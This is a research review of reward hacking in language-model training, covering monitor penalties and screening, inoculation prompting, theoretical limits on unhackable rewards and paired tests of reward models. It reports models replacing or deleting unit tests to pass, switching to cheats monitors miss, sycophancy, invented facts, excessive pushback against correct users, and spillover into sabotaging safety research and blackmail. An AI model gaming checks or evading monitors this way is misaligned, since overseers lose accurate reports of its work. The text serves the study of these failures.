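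Newer models still differ widely in how they handle pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests them on engineering problems in which a student insists that correct work is wrong. On problems the models could solve themselves, Gemini 4 Argon wrongly rejected the student's work 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%. The 1.6% rate is impressive, but a model with a general reluctance to agree with students could also score that low.

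### Exploit or spillover

The resistance to evidence that Ma and colleagues found is spillover by the sorting test. Their anti-pressure pairs all involved a user who merely insisted, so the training never favoured rejecting a reference note, and updating on the note would have served the goal of answering correctly. The habit of holding firm spread to reference notes anyway. The usual remedy for spillover is more varied data, which joint training supplied. It worked well on most combinations, but not all.

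The same behaviour could be a created exploit under a different reward. Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and the user presents good evidence against it. Correcting the answer earns 6 points and repeating it earns 2. If the developers subtract 5 points for every changed answer, correcting it earns 1 and repeating it still earns 2. More examples of valid evidence wouldn't fix this, because the penalty would discourage correct updates in those too. The developers would have to limit the penalty to changes from right to wrong, much as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia limit theirs to false beliefs.

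Agreement can generalize just as resistance does. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user supplies a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm users' answers even when they are wrong. None of its training examples contained a mistake, so filtering out false statements would have removed nothing.

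### Warmth and bluntness in later models

Later releases did swing between warmth and bluntness. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after users complained that it was too cold. The changes included phrases such as "Good question", and according to a statement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) again described the company's most-used model as "now warmer". None of these accounts attributes GPT-5's coldness to the correction of GPT-4o, and the sequence alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

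Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing describes a trade-off more clearly. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. It then had both models continue old conversations in which an earlier Claude model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of these conversations and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to these training choices.

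On another test, in which a second model acted out long conversations from the start, both models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Reducing pushback didn't bring back sycophancy overall, but it seems to have made Opus 4.5 less likely to stop being sycophantic when a conversation was already that way. Anthropic's figures don't include how often either model rejected users who were right, which is where excessive pushback would do the most harm.

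## Punishing, discarding or permitting detected cheating

Penalties for length, refusal or flattery can change the score of any rollout. When a model has a specific way to cheat, developers can instead respond only to the rollouts that use it. They use a monitor, which is a classifier or judging model, to flag suspicious rollouts. They can then subtract reward from a flagged rollout (a penalty) or leave it out of the update (screening). In a third response, inoculation prompting, developers leave the rewards unchanged but tell the model during training that it may use the shortcut. They hope that it won't once they remove the permission.

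### One group of rollouts under each response

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares penalties with screening on programming problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B, earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the unit tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, and a wrong solution can pass. A rollout counts as cheating if it replaces the tests and doesn't solve the problem.

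In the first round of these experiments, in December 2025, the same researchers trained the model three times without a mitigation. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems, compared with almost none before training. On another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

These needless replacements matter. The table shows an invented group of five rollouts and the adjustment GRPO gives each one, assuming the monitor makes no mistakes.

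| Rollout | Original reward | No mitigation | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, replaces the tests | 3.5 | +0.50 | +1.22 | +0.71 |
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 3.5 | +0.50 | +1.22 | +0.71 |
| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 0.5 | −2.00 | −0.82 | −1.41 |
| Wrong, replaces the tests | 3.5 | +0.50 | −0.82 | dropped |
| Wrong, replaces the tests | 3.5 | +0.50 | −0.82 | dropped |
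| **Sum for replacing the tests** | | +1.50 | −0.41 | +0.71 |

Without a mitigation, training makes replacing the tests more likely. The penalty makes it less likely because the two cheating rollouts count against it. Screening removes those two and leaves only the correct solution that replaced the tests and received full reward. Inoculation prompting keeps the adjustments in the "no mitigation" column and changes only the prompt under which the model learns them.

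### Why screening let cheating return

Cheating still took over in four of ten training runs that used screening with a perfect monitor. Wong and colleagues found that the monitor had removed every cheating rollout, but many of the remaining rollouts also replaced the tests, either alongside a correct solution or in a failed attempt to cheat. Training reinforced the ones with correct solutions. A policy that has learned to replace the tests every time will also do it on problems it can't solve. Screening never discourages this, because a dropped rollout has no effect on the policy.

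The earlier December experiments found less cheating with perfect screening, only 0.9%, but this came from just three runs, each with 200 training steps instead of 400. Across all the monitors tested in that round, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

This is a failed mitigation, since the cheating is the same as before and training rewards no new form of it. The obvious fix is to flag every rollout that replaces the tests, whether or not its solution is correct. Wong and colleagues take a step toward this by combining screening with a more sensitive monitor. However, a more sensitive monitor can drop many rollouts, leaving fewer to learn from. In one December run, the monitor was dropping more than half of the rollouts, and the few cheating ones it missed then dominated the updates.

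### False alarms and the size of a penalty

Penalties depend more on the monitor's accuracy, because a false alarm on a correct solution discourages everything in it, including the good code. Wong and colleagues measured this effect by randomly flipping some of the correct labels to simulate monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. More accurate monitors led to less cheating and better programming. In the December round, at equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced the model's programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

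The rewards in this setting show how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the monitor judges a fraction *a* of rollouts correctly, whether or not they cheat, and an honest attempt solves the problem with probability *p*. With a penalty of *P*, successful cheating earns 3.5 − *aP* on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*p* − (1 − *a*)*P*. The honest attempt earns more when

*P* > 3(1 − *p*)/(2*a* − 1)

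| Monitor accuracy | Penalty needed if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time | Penalty needed if they never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.44 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 4.88 | 7.50 |
| 50% | None is enough | None is enough |

Wong and colleagues usually set the penalty at 3, equal to the reward for passing. With a monitor that is 90% accurate, cheating then earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns about 1.25. But on a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns only 0.2, less than cheating. Cheating did emerge in one of the December runs with a 90% accurate monitor, and the researchers attributed it to too small a penalty. They calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

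However, a penalty of 4 is harsher on code that doesn't cheat. If the monitor wrongly flags a correct solution, its reward drops from 3.5 to −0.5, while a wrong solution that the monitor passes keeps its 0.5. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, the penalty needed for unsolvable problems would lower the reward for three in ten correct solutions to −4.

These calculations assume that the monitor's mistakes are random, but the real monitors in the study did worse than simulated ones with the same or lower accuracy. Training against a monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't flag.

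### When a penalty makes an empty answer pay

Some of the penalties in these experiments created a new exploit. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion, scored from 0 to 1, instead of a fixed penalty for each flagged rollout. At the highest setting, a score of 1 subtracted 6 points, twice the reward for passing the tests. In 40% of the runs at that setting, the model stopped trying to solve the problems. In these and similar runs, it wrote functions that returned their input unchanged, printed an irrelevant greeting, filled the page with blank lines or returned nothing at all.

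This happens because the penalty can make an honest attempt score lower than an empty answer. Before training, the model solved about 20% of these problems, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 on average, while an empty answer earned 0. If the monitor gives ordinary code an average suspicion score of 0.2, the penalty is 1.2, which lowers the average reward for an honest attempt to −0.1. An empty answer contains nothing suspicious, so it still earns 0.

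Such collapses were rare, at 12 of 670 training runs, and two of those came from a reward that gave partial credit. Penalties with a low weight, or monitors that flagged very few rollouts, didn't stop the cheating at all. A useful penalty is large enough to outweigh the reward for cheating, but not so large that avoiding it becomes the main way to gain reward.

### A cheat the monitor doesn't cover

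A penalty can also lead a model to switch to a different cheat, even when every flag is correct. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on *Countdown-Code*, after it had learned to imitate the same slightly contaminated examples as Khalifa's model. Their monitor recognised one cheat, replacing the test with one that always passes. Under a penalty, the model stopped doing this completely, but in about 26% of its rollouts it deleted the part of the test that checks whether the answer uses each number once.

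Deleting that check had always earned full reward, so this is a displaced exploit and a clear case of the nearest unblocked strategy. Before reinforcement learning, the model already deleted the check in 1.6% of its attempts, nearly as often as it replaced the test (2.0%). The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected, because the penalty never applied to deleting the check. A developer who relied on this monitor would have measured a cheating rate of zero.

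Ward and colleagues propose using the flags to choose which parameters a rollout updates. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. An unflagged rollout updates both sets, but a flagged rollout updates only the second, which the developers delete after training. The monitor never changes a reward, so switching to a cheat the monitor misses earns the model no extra reward. After the deletion, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. Adding and deleting the parameters without using the flags left cheating at about 22%.

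The method also trains the remaining parameters on a separate set of tasks without loopholes, and developers may not have such a set they trust. The main reinforcement learning result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model with three known cheats, but it suggests that some of the problems with imperfect monitors come from using their verdicts in the reward.

### Easier problems and the supply of honest reward

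The formula above requires a smaller penalty as *p* rises, so easier problems should make cheating less attractive. Wong and colleagues tested this with three sets of programming problems, which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without any monitor, cheating took over in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. When cheating appeared on the easiest set, it came about 70 steps later, and the trained model solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Doubling the training on the easiest set changed little, which is some evidence that easier problems do more than delay cheating.

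GRPO's comparison within each group strengthens this effect. If one rollout in a group of 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 fail, the cheating rollout gets an adjustment of +3.87. If eight of those 15 instead solve the problem honestly, the cheating rollout and the eight honest ones each get only +0.88.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw the same pressure at work in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models that they trained on medium and hard programming problems. The scoring matched Wong's, and the models could again rewrite the test function. Cheating came in three phases:

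1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but seldom gained by it. Their new tests still made real checks, which their own solutions failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. This soon dominated training.

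The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never reached the third phase, while Llama, which solved fewer, still reached it. To isolate the cause, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought the cheating back sooner.

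The models stopped cheating because their first attempts failed, and started again when they found a different form that worked. This wasn't a second-order exploit, because nobody had added a penalty or blocked anything between the phases. On a graph of the cheating rate, though, it could easily look like a mitigation that worked for a while and then failed.

### Penalties that can't become a bonus

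Wu and Tang propose a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in the model's activity to define a "shortcut" direction. The method scores each rollout by how far its activity points in that direction, then converts the score to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the group's average.

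Wu and Tang subtract α × max(*z*, 0) from the reward, which is zero for every rollout at or below the average. Simply subtracting α*z* would add reward whenever *z* is negative, as it is for about half of any group. They feared that this would teach the model to seek low shortcut scores for their own sake.

The table shows what this prevents, using α = 2 and four invented rollouts with shortcut scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0. The scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

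| Rollout | Original reward | *z* | Reward minus 2*z* | Reward minus 2 × max(*z*, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 3.5 | +1.41 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Ordinary wrong solution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution with a low shortcut score | 0.5 | −1.41 | 3.33 | 0.50 |

Both versions remove the advantage of cheating. But under the two-sided version, a useless answer with a low shortcut score gets almost as much reward as a correct one, and more when α is above 2.12. That would be a new exploit created by the fix. The one-sided version avoids it without weakening the penalty on the cheating rollout. It still leaves some incentive to lower the shortcut score, because a cheating rollout with an average score would keep its 3.5 points.

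A one-sided penalty based on a group average also has a drawback when no rollout cheats. Some rollouts are always above the average, so the method penalises them for small, meaningless differences. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, this penalty lowered its success rate from 15.2% to 12.7%, although they regard differences of that size as within the test's margin of error.

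A second version scales the reward down instead of subtracting from it, and worked better with the loophole open. The table gives the share of test problems on which the trained model cheated, and then the share it solved when it couldn't rewrite the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 99.9%, 1.2% | 78.9%, 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judging model | 31.6%, 8.1% | 23.6%, 4.3% |
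| One-sided penalty, subtracted | 64.8%, 4.2% | 47.8%, 3.0% |
| One-sided penalty, scaled | 24.9%, 12.0% | 15.1%, 5.1% |
| Loophole closed during training | 2.5%, 15.2% | 1.9%, 6.8% |

At the strength Wu and Tang used, the published formula for the scaled version gives any rollout above the average a reward of zero or less, even if its solution is correct. Correct solutions would still earn more than wrong ones on average, as long as both are equally likely to be above the average, which may be why training without the loophole hardly suffered. Neither version came close to the result of closing the loophole. Wu and Tang say that restricting access to the tests would usually be simpler, and that they left the loophole open to study the cheating.

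Wong and colleagues used another one-sided term in a task where the model writes biographies. Early in training, the model had written extremely simple sentences, so they subtracted up to 1 point for text below a grade 15 reading level. The term doesn't reward making prose harder to read than grade 15, which was sensible because models that cheated on this task often wrote at grade 25 or above.

### Sycophancy and invented facts

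Wong and colleagues used the biography task and one other to test whether their lessons apply outside programming. In the other task, the model answers patients' medical questions. Each question ends with the patient's suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong.

Agreeing with a mistaken patient therefore gets a reliable reward of 0.5, and the model's own answer gets more reward on average only if it is right more than half the time. Before training, the model was right on about 25% of the standard questions and 56% of an easier set, so its own answers would get more reward on average than agreeing only on the easier set.

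A basic probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, didn't reduce sycophancy here, and a basic judging model reduced it only partly. The researchers then made both monitors more sensitive, used the easier questions, switched the probe from penalties to screening, and chose a stronger judge. Sycophantic answers fell by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the reward for agreement. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge.

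The improved probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers in a benchmark but also flagged 48% of the others, so screening was discarding a lot of good material. Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions without a suggested diagnosis, but that test would not detect a model that had become reluctant to agree with patients who were right. Other evaluations of sycophancy fixes have the same gap.

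In the biography task, the reward combines the number of facts in a paragraph, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. The number of facts has double weight, which creates the loophole. Without a monitor, the model filled its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The basic monitors had almost no effect. With a stronger, more sensitive judge, the cheating disappeared and the share of true facts reached 0.32, but the improved probe reduced cheating by only 9 points.

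Restoring the intended weights might not have been enough to make truthful biographies score higher. Counting every component once was supposed to remove the loophole, but the model that invented facts still scored higher in total (1.46) than the model trained with the best judge (1.25). When Wong and colleagues trained on that reward from the start, however, the model didn't invent facts wholesale, and 49% of its facts were true.

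### Removing the examples before training

Developers can discard cheating as it appears during reinforcement learning, but they can also screen the examples a model imitates beforehand. Khalifa's team did this for *Countdown-Code*, and it worked better than any other method they tried. Timing probably explains why Wong's screening runs turned out differently. A model that has never imitated the cheat produces it so rarely that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to amplify.

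The team had kept only the examples that passed the test, which is common practice, but the cheating examples passed it too, so they had to check each answer against the original puzzle to find them. Khalifa and colleagues point out that filtering needs this exact check only once, on a fixed set of examples. Their penalty needs a detector throughout training, but a simple one is enough, because cheating in this task always involves editing a file in a way that a program can spot.

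Imperfect filtering still has some value. A further experiment with three small models kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B later cheated in about 19% of its attempts, compared with 45 to 52% when the share was 10 or 20%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the lower share only delayed the cheating, which reached about 80% either way. Filtering also can't prevent a cheat that the model discovers for itself, as Qwen3-4B did in Wong's experiments.

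### Giving the model permission

Inoculation prompting lets the model cheat during training but is meant to limit what it learns from doing so. *Countdown-Code* added text to the training prompt explaining that the model could override the checking function so that the test always passed. Two models then cheated in nearly all their training attempts. When Khalifa's team removed the text, the cheating almost disappeared.

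This is probably because the instruction already makes cheating likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. This fits Anthropic's original experiments, in which prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also gave better protection afterwards. Those experiments trained models only to imitate examples and did not test reinforcement learning. They also showed that the method is limited, because developers have to know about a behaviour before they can write a prompt for it.

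The main danger of permitting cheating is spillover, in which the model learns to cheat and then also does so on prompts that don't permit it. Permission also wastes training, because the model learns nothing about the task from a group in which every rollout cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, the true reward fell early in training under inoculation and only partly recovered.

Later results were less favourable. In the December 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B, some inoculated models rarely cheated after training, while others had almost completely learned to cheat. The prompt that protected best also damaged programming ability the most. Ward and colleagues tried several inoculation prompts on *Countdown-Code*, and even the best one reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. But inoculation did as well as their own method when only half the training prompts contained a loophole.

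Differences in how specific the prompts were may explain some of the disagreement. Khalifa's prompt named the exact cheat the model had already imitated, and the most protective prompt in the December experiments also described the loophole. With a vaguer permission, the model has to learn more of the cheating in training. If this is right, inoculation works best against exploits that developers already understand, which are also the easiest to remove from the environment.

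### Whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour

Developers also use inoculation to stop cheating on tests from turning into worse behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat in the company's training environments for programming. The models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although no reward encouraged this. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made them behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when working as agents, so testing only conversations would have missed the problem.

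Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. They still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other misbehaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of this technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Independent replications disagree on whether inoculation prompting helps. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that cheating was often the only way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in test scenarios. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but scored about the same in these scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny partly reused,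 had earlier found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tried. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates, but it then learned to cheat faster and became more misaligned than models that had not received the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary cheating models. The researchers suggest that the documents, which were supposed to break the link between cheating and bad behaviour, strengthened it.

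These studies measure two different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The *Countdown-Code* and Qwen3-4B experiments tested whether a model still cheats once permission is removed, and found cheating rates from almost zero to almost 100%. Anthropic's study and its replications tested whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour, and two of the three found that inoculation prevents that misbehaviour. A developer could reasonably use inoculation to limit the harm from cheats that a monitor misses, but the evidence that it stops the cheating itself is much weaker.

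## Finding new exploits before a model is released

Developers found most of the faults described so far after a training run had gone wrong or users had reported them. They could have found some earlier by working through the reward formula, probing the reward model, or searching the training environment for loopholes.

### Working out what a new term rewards

Developers can do the simplest check on paper. For each term they add to a reward, they look for the easiest behaviour that satisfies it, then calculate how strong the term must be before that behaviour earns more reward than the intended one.

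Let *R*(*x*) be the original reward of a behaviour *x*, and let the new term add λ*M*(*x*), where λ is its strength. If the intended behaviour *w* scores higher under the original reward, and *x* satisfies the new term better than *w* does, then *x* overtakes *w* when

λ > (*R*(*w*) − *R*(*x*)) / (*M*(*x*) − *M*(*w*))

In the library example, the checker added 1 point for each real book. The original reward was 4 for the list of six irrelevant books and 6 for the honest answer, which cited one book. The threshold is (6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or 0.4 points per book, so a bonus of 1 was far too high. A bonus of 0.3 wouldn't have been safe either, because the model could list more books. If a list of 20 still had an original reward of 4, the threshold would fall to 2/19, or about 0.11. The library could have worked out before training that the total bonus needed a cap.

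The same check can show that a formula avoids a particular fault. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained to work as agents, describes a length penalty that applies only to successful rollouts, and only when enough rollouts in the group succeeded. The penalty grows as a rollout runs further past a reference length, up to a fixed maximum. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the maximum penalty is below 1, no successful rollout, however long, can score below a failed one. A fixed deduction per token has no such limit. A lucky guess can still outscore a long, careful solution, but by at most the maximum penalty.

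### What theory rules out

Ideally, developers could prove that a repaired reward has no exploits left. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proof would require. They call two rewards hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J* is a policy's expected total reward. If *J*₁ comes from the proxy and *J*₂ from the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy that improves on the proxy never gets worse in truth.

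In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, that set is at least as good for the owner.

This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy gives the worse robot the higher score.

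Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same total, or if both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward.)

The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. Suppose a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two with different odds produces every score in between. Suppose another policy scores the same as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but the same as one with a 40% chance under the true reward. A mixture with a 50% chance would score below this policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward,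 so the pair would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The result still holds if developers consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, so ignoring low-scoring policies doesn't help.

The proof concerns policies that choose at random, as a language model does when it picks words, so it is strong evidence that no patch will be final. Unless the repaired reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, some change to the policy will raise the repaired reward and lower the true one. The proof doesn't strictly cover neural networks, which have far too few parameters to represent every possible policy, but there is no reason to think this restriction removes the harmful changes in particular.

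Patches can still be useful despite the theorem. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts a trivial misranking the same as a disastrous one. It also ignores whether training would ever reach the misranked policies, so a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the definition as too restrictive and use a proxy's correlation with the true reward instead.

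Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that their repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies, the best policy for that reward and the reference policy. Such a guarantee doesn't cover policies outside the set. Testing has the same limitation, because any test compares a finite number of behaviours.

### Whether developers could have foreseen the earlier faults

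The table applies the pencil-and-paper check to four mitigations, using the invented numbers from the earlier examples.

| Mitigation | Easiest way to satisfy it | When that beats the intended behaviour | Foreseeable on paper? | Test that would show the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty estimated from sampled words, with top-k sampling | Shift probability to words the generator never picks | At any strength above zero | Yes, for someone who checks the sampling settings | Run the trained model with full sampling |
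| Charge per token | Guess without reasoning | Above 0.00025 points per token | Yes, but the threshold depends on measured accuracy | Compare accuracy with and without the charge, at several levels of difficulty |
| Reward for refusing harmful requests | Refuse whenever in doubt | When the chance of harm exceeds 10% | Partly, because the formula predicts refusals of doubtful requests but not of school maths | Try harmless requests, both suspicious-sounding and ordinary |
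| Deduction for changing an answer | Never change an answer | Above 4 points | Yes for a deduction, no for training on examples | Mix valid corrections with unsupported objections |

These verdicts benefit from hindsight, because training runs had already produced the behaviours in the second column or somebody had already worked them out. A developer working in advance would have to pick these behaviours out from many other possibilities, most of which would never cause trouble.

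The method also makes wrong predictions. When Han and colleagues rewarded brevity in wrong answers as well as correct ones, the formula seemed to favour short guesses, but the model's answers stayed long.

Spillover is a more serious gap because no reward favours the behaviour. Ma and colleagues did not penalise models for changing an answer, so a search for high-scoring behaviours would not have revealed that some of their models would ignore sound reference notes.

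### Testing a behaviour together with its opposite

If a test measures only the fault that developers are trying to fix, a model with the opposite fault can get a perfect score. Paired tests avoid this by including cases where the behaviour is wrong and cases where it is right.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way. They chose questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the reward model favoured that answer.

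| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer (ideal 0%) | Favours the user's right answer (ideal 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

AllenAI's model would look almost perfect in a test that used only correct suggestions, but it also favoured more than half of the wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B did well on both, so a reward model can favour correct suggestions without favouring most wrong ones. When Fein and colleagues tried to edit the preference for agreement out of the reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. A test that used only wrong suggestions would have counted that edit as a success.

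A similar test for length used school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). A reward model that judges only correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did so more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

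The developers of the newer models had chosen their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. If so, the change allowed short wrong answers to score well, which the old preference would not have favoured. However, the comparison used different reward models rather than one model before and after the change, so this cause is likely but not certain.

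A simpler measurement could have been misleading. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.27), possibly because longer answers are often better. A developer who saw only that number might have corrected further for length and made the overcorrection worse.

Paired tests require someone to know which answer is right. Most of these tests used maths or factual questions, and pairs are much harder to build for advice or creative writing.

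### Testing a reward model before and after a repair

A repair can also affect biases it wasn't aimed at, so developers can run the same set of tests before and after the repair. Fein and colleagues tested for five biases, two of which were newly identified in reward models: a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, and a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Any set of tests is therefore likely to be incomplete.

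The repair compares the reward model's internal activity on two versions of an answer, such as a wordy one and a concise one. The average difference gives a direction, and the repair removes activity along that direction before the model computes a score. At full strength, it removes all of it.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, so the repairs seemed to do almost no harm. Results were more mixed on a narrower test, in which each reward model scored answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence. The test measured whether the model gave higher scores to more confident answers on the questions it could answer correctly. The table shows this correlation, where higher is better.

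| Reward model | No repair | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The full-strength repair doubled the correlation in one model and cut it by more than half in the other two. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in all three. So developers can't assume that a repair that works on one reward model is safe for another.

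Even a thorough set of tests is limited to answers that already exist. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, GRPO training produced overconfident answers instead of long ones after developers' usual kind of fix for length. Suppose a reward model favours both length and confidence, and all the answers in the test set are about equally confident. Once the preference for length is gone, the tests won't reveal the preference for confidence, because confidence hardly varies. Training can then produce answers far more confident than any in the test set, and these score highest. If the reward model favoured confidence before the fix, this is a displaced exploit.

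Developers have to train a policy on the repaired reward and examine what the policy writes to detect a new exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published works on mitigations and finds that none reports the evidence needed to certify that a repair is real.

Fein and colleagues took a step in this direction by having the repaired reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each question. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing among 64 answers tests the reward harder than scoring a fixed set does, but all 64 still come from a model that hasn't trained on the repaired reward.

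### Training an attacker

Checking a reward model for known biases won't find unknown ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a method in which a language model, called the Hacker, learns to exploit a reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognise the resulting answers using the reward model's internal activity. The Auditor estimates the probability, *A*, that an answer is genuine.

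The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log *A*, where *A* is the Auditor's rating of the answer, minus a KL penalty that keeps the writing plausible. An answer rated 0.9 loses 0.05 points, while one rated 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore searches for answers that score well and look genuine to the Auditor.

The Auditor learns from examples of genuine and suspicious answers. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred. The suspicious ones come from the Hacker. They score higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt, but differ from the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer does.

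The researchers compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups average scores of 0.91 and 0.89, so its score was almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The Auditor's error rates ranged from 4% to 9%, depending on the task.

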